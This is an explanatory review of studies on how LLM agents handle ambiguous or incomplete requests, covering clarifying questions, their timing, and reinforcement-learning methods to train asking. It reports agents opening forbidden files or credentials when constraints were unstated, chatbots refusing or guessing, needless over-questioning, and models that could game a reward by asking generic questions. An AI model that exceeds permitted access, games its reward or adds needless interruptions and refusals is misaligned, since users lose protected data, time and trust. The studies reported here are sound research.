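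These examples come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's summaries of the updates mention small edits that aren't listed, but no change to the guidance on clarifying questions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document OpenAI's "formal framework" for model behavior, though OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its released models didn't yet fully follow it.

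### Early chatbots

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy and colleagues described three ways chatbots mishandled underspecified requests: making wrong assumptions, hedging with long answers, or refusing. They suggested that training caused this, because raters had judged one reply at a time and so had little reason to reward a clarifying question. Wrong assumptions remain common, for example among the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested.

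### Unclear goals and unclear constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, studied how agents handle ambiguous or missing information. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, which they had adapted for the study. One version stated everything. Each of the other six made one thing ambiguous or left it out: the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files the agent may open). In a file-counting task, for example, the version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary instead of an exact line count. The version with a missing goal named the file but not what to produce.

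They combined five models with four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs the tools it chooses. They ran every version three times on each of the 20 combinations, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. Automatic checks recorded whether the agent finished the intended task and obeyed its constraints, including any the request left out. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to wait for a reply was counted as not finishing the task.

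| Version of the request | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Did both | Did both, with answers to its questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
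| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

On average, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0 points. Unclear context cut completion by about 51 points and led agents to use the most tokens, probably because they were comparing possible sources.

When instructions left out constraints, agents finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions. A user can easily see that a task is unfinished, but someone who checked only the result would have no reason to suspect that the agent had opened a forbidden file.

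None of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints both finished the task and obeyed every rule. This is a harsh standard, because an agent can't follow an arbitrary rule that nobody mentioned, and the researchers deliberately included tools that broke the rules. But some rules protected credentials and private profiles, and a careful assistant might have checked before opening those.

### Which failures could questions repair?

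To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues looked at which runs contained a question. Let C be 1 if the agent asked at least one question and 0 if it didn't, and let J be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated success is

J_clar = (1 − C) · J + C · F

A run keeps its original result unless the agent asked a question, in which case the run gets the result that the agent would probably have achieved with complete instructions.

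The estimated gain was 24.1 points for missing goals but about 3 points for either kind of unclear constraint. Agents obeyed the rules 98.7% of the time when the request stated them, which suggests that answers can prevent violations. The gain for constraints was small because agents seldom asked. An agent without a goal may not know what to produce, which gives it a reason to stop, but it can finish the work without knowing about a prohibition.

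The figures also give a rough estimate of how often agents asked. Success with missing constraints was zero, so the whole 3.2-point gain comes from runs in which agents asked questions. If the tasks in those runs were of average difficulty, agents asked in about 4% of cases (3.2 ÷ 76.5). With missing goals, they must have asked in at least 24% of runs, because each run can add at most one success.

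The estimates are generous in one way, because they assume that the reply to any question supplies everything missing, including rules the agent didn't ask about. A real user might answer a question about a file format without mentioning that the agent shouldn't open the payroll folder.

Missing information lowered observed success more than ambiguous information did, but it also produced larger estimated gains from questions. For goals, estimated success was higher when the goal was missing (36.6%) than when it was ambiguous (31.6%). Similarly, Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident wrong assumptions when details were replaced with vague phrases such as "the file," while deleting the details entirely sometimes made the gap easier for agents to recognize. These results suggest that a vague request can be riskier than one that is obviously missing information.

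The harness also affected how often agents asked. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the most successful of the five models with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth with incomplete ones. The model alone is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will handle missing information.

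Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use, since agents rarely ask about this.

### Models have different habits

Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, who answered only about the details that the researchers had removed. This table shows how often four models used it and how much their success rates changed, in percentage points, on 100 tasks with various software tools and 100 software repairs:

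| Model | Tool tasks: runs with a question | Change in success | Repairs: runs with a question | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | +32 | 81% | +22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | +32 | 11% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | +26 | 12% | +4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | +21 | 0% | −1 |

On the tool tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 while asking well under half as many questions. On the repairs, GPT-5.2 asked readily, which raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash dropped one point without asking any questions, which suggests that very small differences are noise.

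A model judge flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions. Across all models, the most common complaint was that an agent had put several questions in one message. That may be less of a fault than it seems, because one message with three questions interrupts the user only once.

Agents also responded to information about what a question would cost. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was waiting to answer questions, and in others that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. These are the results for 300 runs of the tool tasks, with partial credit for each completed step:

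| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in score from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 62 extra questions between the first two rows raised the score by 6.6 points, but the next 80 raised it by only 2.3. If the user's time matters, the later questions may not have been worth asking, although the agent scored highest with them. These results also suggest that users can help by stating in the prompt how much they mind interruptions.

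### Asking at the right time

An agent may take dozens of steps on a task, so it also has to decide when to ask. Suppose it spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second step would have saved nearly all that work.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this with a limit on the value of an answer. If V(0) is its value at the start and D(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail, then

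V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − D(t))

If 60% of the agent's work so far depended on the missing detail, and the agent can't undo that work, an answer has at most 40% of its original value.

To measure the effect of timing, they took 84 incomplete tasks from the collection that Pu and colleagues had built and supplied the missing detail at set points, whether or not the agent would have asked for it. On the tool tasks, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts this often:

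| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the usual number of steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the 30% mark. The benefit of learning an input was smaller and faded more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some inputs by exploring.

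These results don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer past the midpoint is worse than none for any kind of detail. For goals, scores with a late answer were practically the same as with no answer. For constraints on software repairs, an answer after 90% of the steps still raised success from 56% to 68%. The samples were also small, with 5 to 28 combinations of model and task for each kind of detail, so only the large drop for goals is clear.

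In another 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, agents could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions came much too late to help when the request left out the goal. Waiting can make sense for other missing details, since OpenAI wants models to look for an answer themselves before interrupting the user.

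GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in half of Gulati and colleagues' sessions. That isn't obviously excessive when every request has something missing, though they call the model an "over-clarifier." In Pu and colleagues' experiments, the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs on office tasks from the same source. The two studies didn't use identical tasks, but their results differ enough to suggest, as the NullClaw results do, that how often a model asks depends heavily on the set-up.

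### Training models to ask

Telling a model to ask when it needs to doesn't necessarily work. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* with questions about financial tables. One question was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong figure. A trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

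Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model by reinforcement learning with three rewards. One is for the accuracy of the final answer. Another is for how much the user's reply to a question helps. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer y* with and without the reply:

gain = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without it)

If the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. Training multiplies the gain by 0.3, so the question gets a reward of about 0.42. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is zero.

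The third reward concerns when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gets nothing either way for answering one directly. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where F1 measures the overlap between the words of the final answer and the correct one:

| Method | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | F1 (0 to 1) |
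|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Prompt to ask every time | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt to choose | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Imitating example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for helpful replies | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |

When the prompt let the untrained model choose whether to ask for clarification, it did so more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Imitating example conversations with clarifying questions improved its answers but didn't get it to ask. The reward for asking at the right time did the most to make the model ask, and the reward for helpful replies made its questions more useful.

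The results come from small models and one training run per setting. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, always had a clear goal and answered accurately, which is often not true of real users. The method also needs training questions already labeled as ambiguous or clear.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward to train a separate small model that asks questions on an agent's behalf. They tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline:

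| Model asking the questions | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Trained to please a judge of question quality | 2.9 | 13.2% |
| Trained on how much the reply helps | 1.3 | 17.8% |

The untrained model asked many questions, but they didn't help. Training on a judge's ratings of the questions gave worse average results than asking nothing, although it helped on the shop tasks. The best version asked the fewest questions. The differences are only a few points on 165 tasks, but the trained model raised success by an average of 3.7% across five agents.

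This kind of training can also fail if the simulated user reveals the goal in response to any question, because the model can then earn its reward by asking generic ones. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

These experiments partly support the explanation by Herlihy and colleagues. A judge who rates a question by itself can reward one that sounds good but gets nothing useful from the user, and rewards based on the user's reply work better. The experiments don't establish that commercial chatbots tend to guess because of human ratings. Testing that would require comparing models trained on ratings of single responses with otherwise identical models trained on ratings of whole conversations.

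### Asking too much

A model can fail its users by asking too much as well as by guessing too much. In the tests of CIGAsk, asking every time gave a lower F1 score than never asking, even without counting the user's time.

CIGAsk asks for clarification on about 26% of clear questions, and only about 16% of the financial questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 financial questions, it would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

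Suppose again that a question takes 2 minutes and a wrong guess wastes 10, and that the model would guess right on half of the ambiguous questions. Asking all 358 questions would take 716 minutes, and the 140 useful ones would save 700, so the user would get better answers but save no time. If a wrong figure were going into a company's accounts, L would be much higher and the questions would easily be worth asking. The model asked less often, about 6% and 9% of the time, on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on.

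Needless questions can also make agents less safe. OpenAI warns that if an agent asks users to confirm trivial actions, they may get used to approving everything. After approving twenty harmless steps, a user may approve the deletion of a folder without reading the request.

Tests in which every request has a gap can't measure whether a model asks too often, because a model that always asked would look ideal. A fair test also needs complete requests and requests with harmless omissions. About a quarter of the tasks that Pu and colleagues built have omissions that agents could reliably work around. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* included cases where the model should simply act, and those cases accounted for most of GPT-6 Astra's errors.
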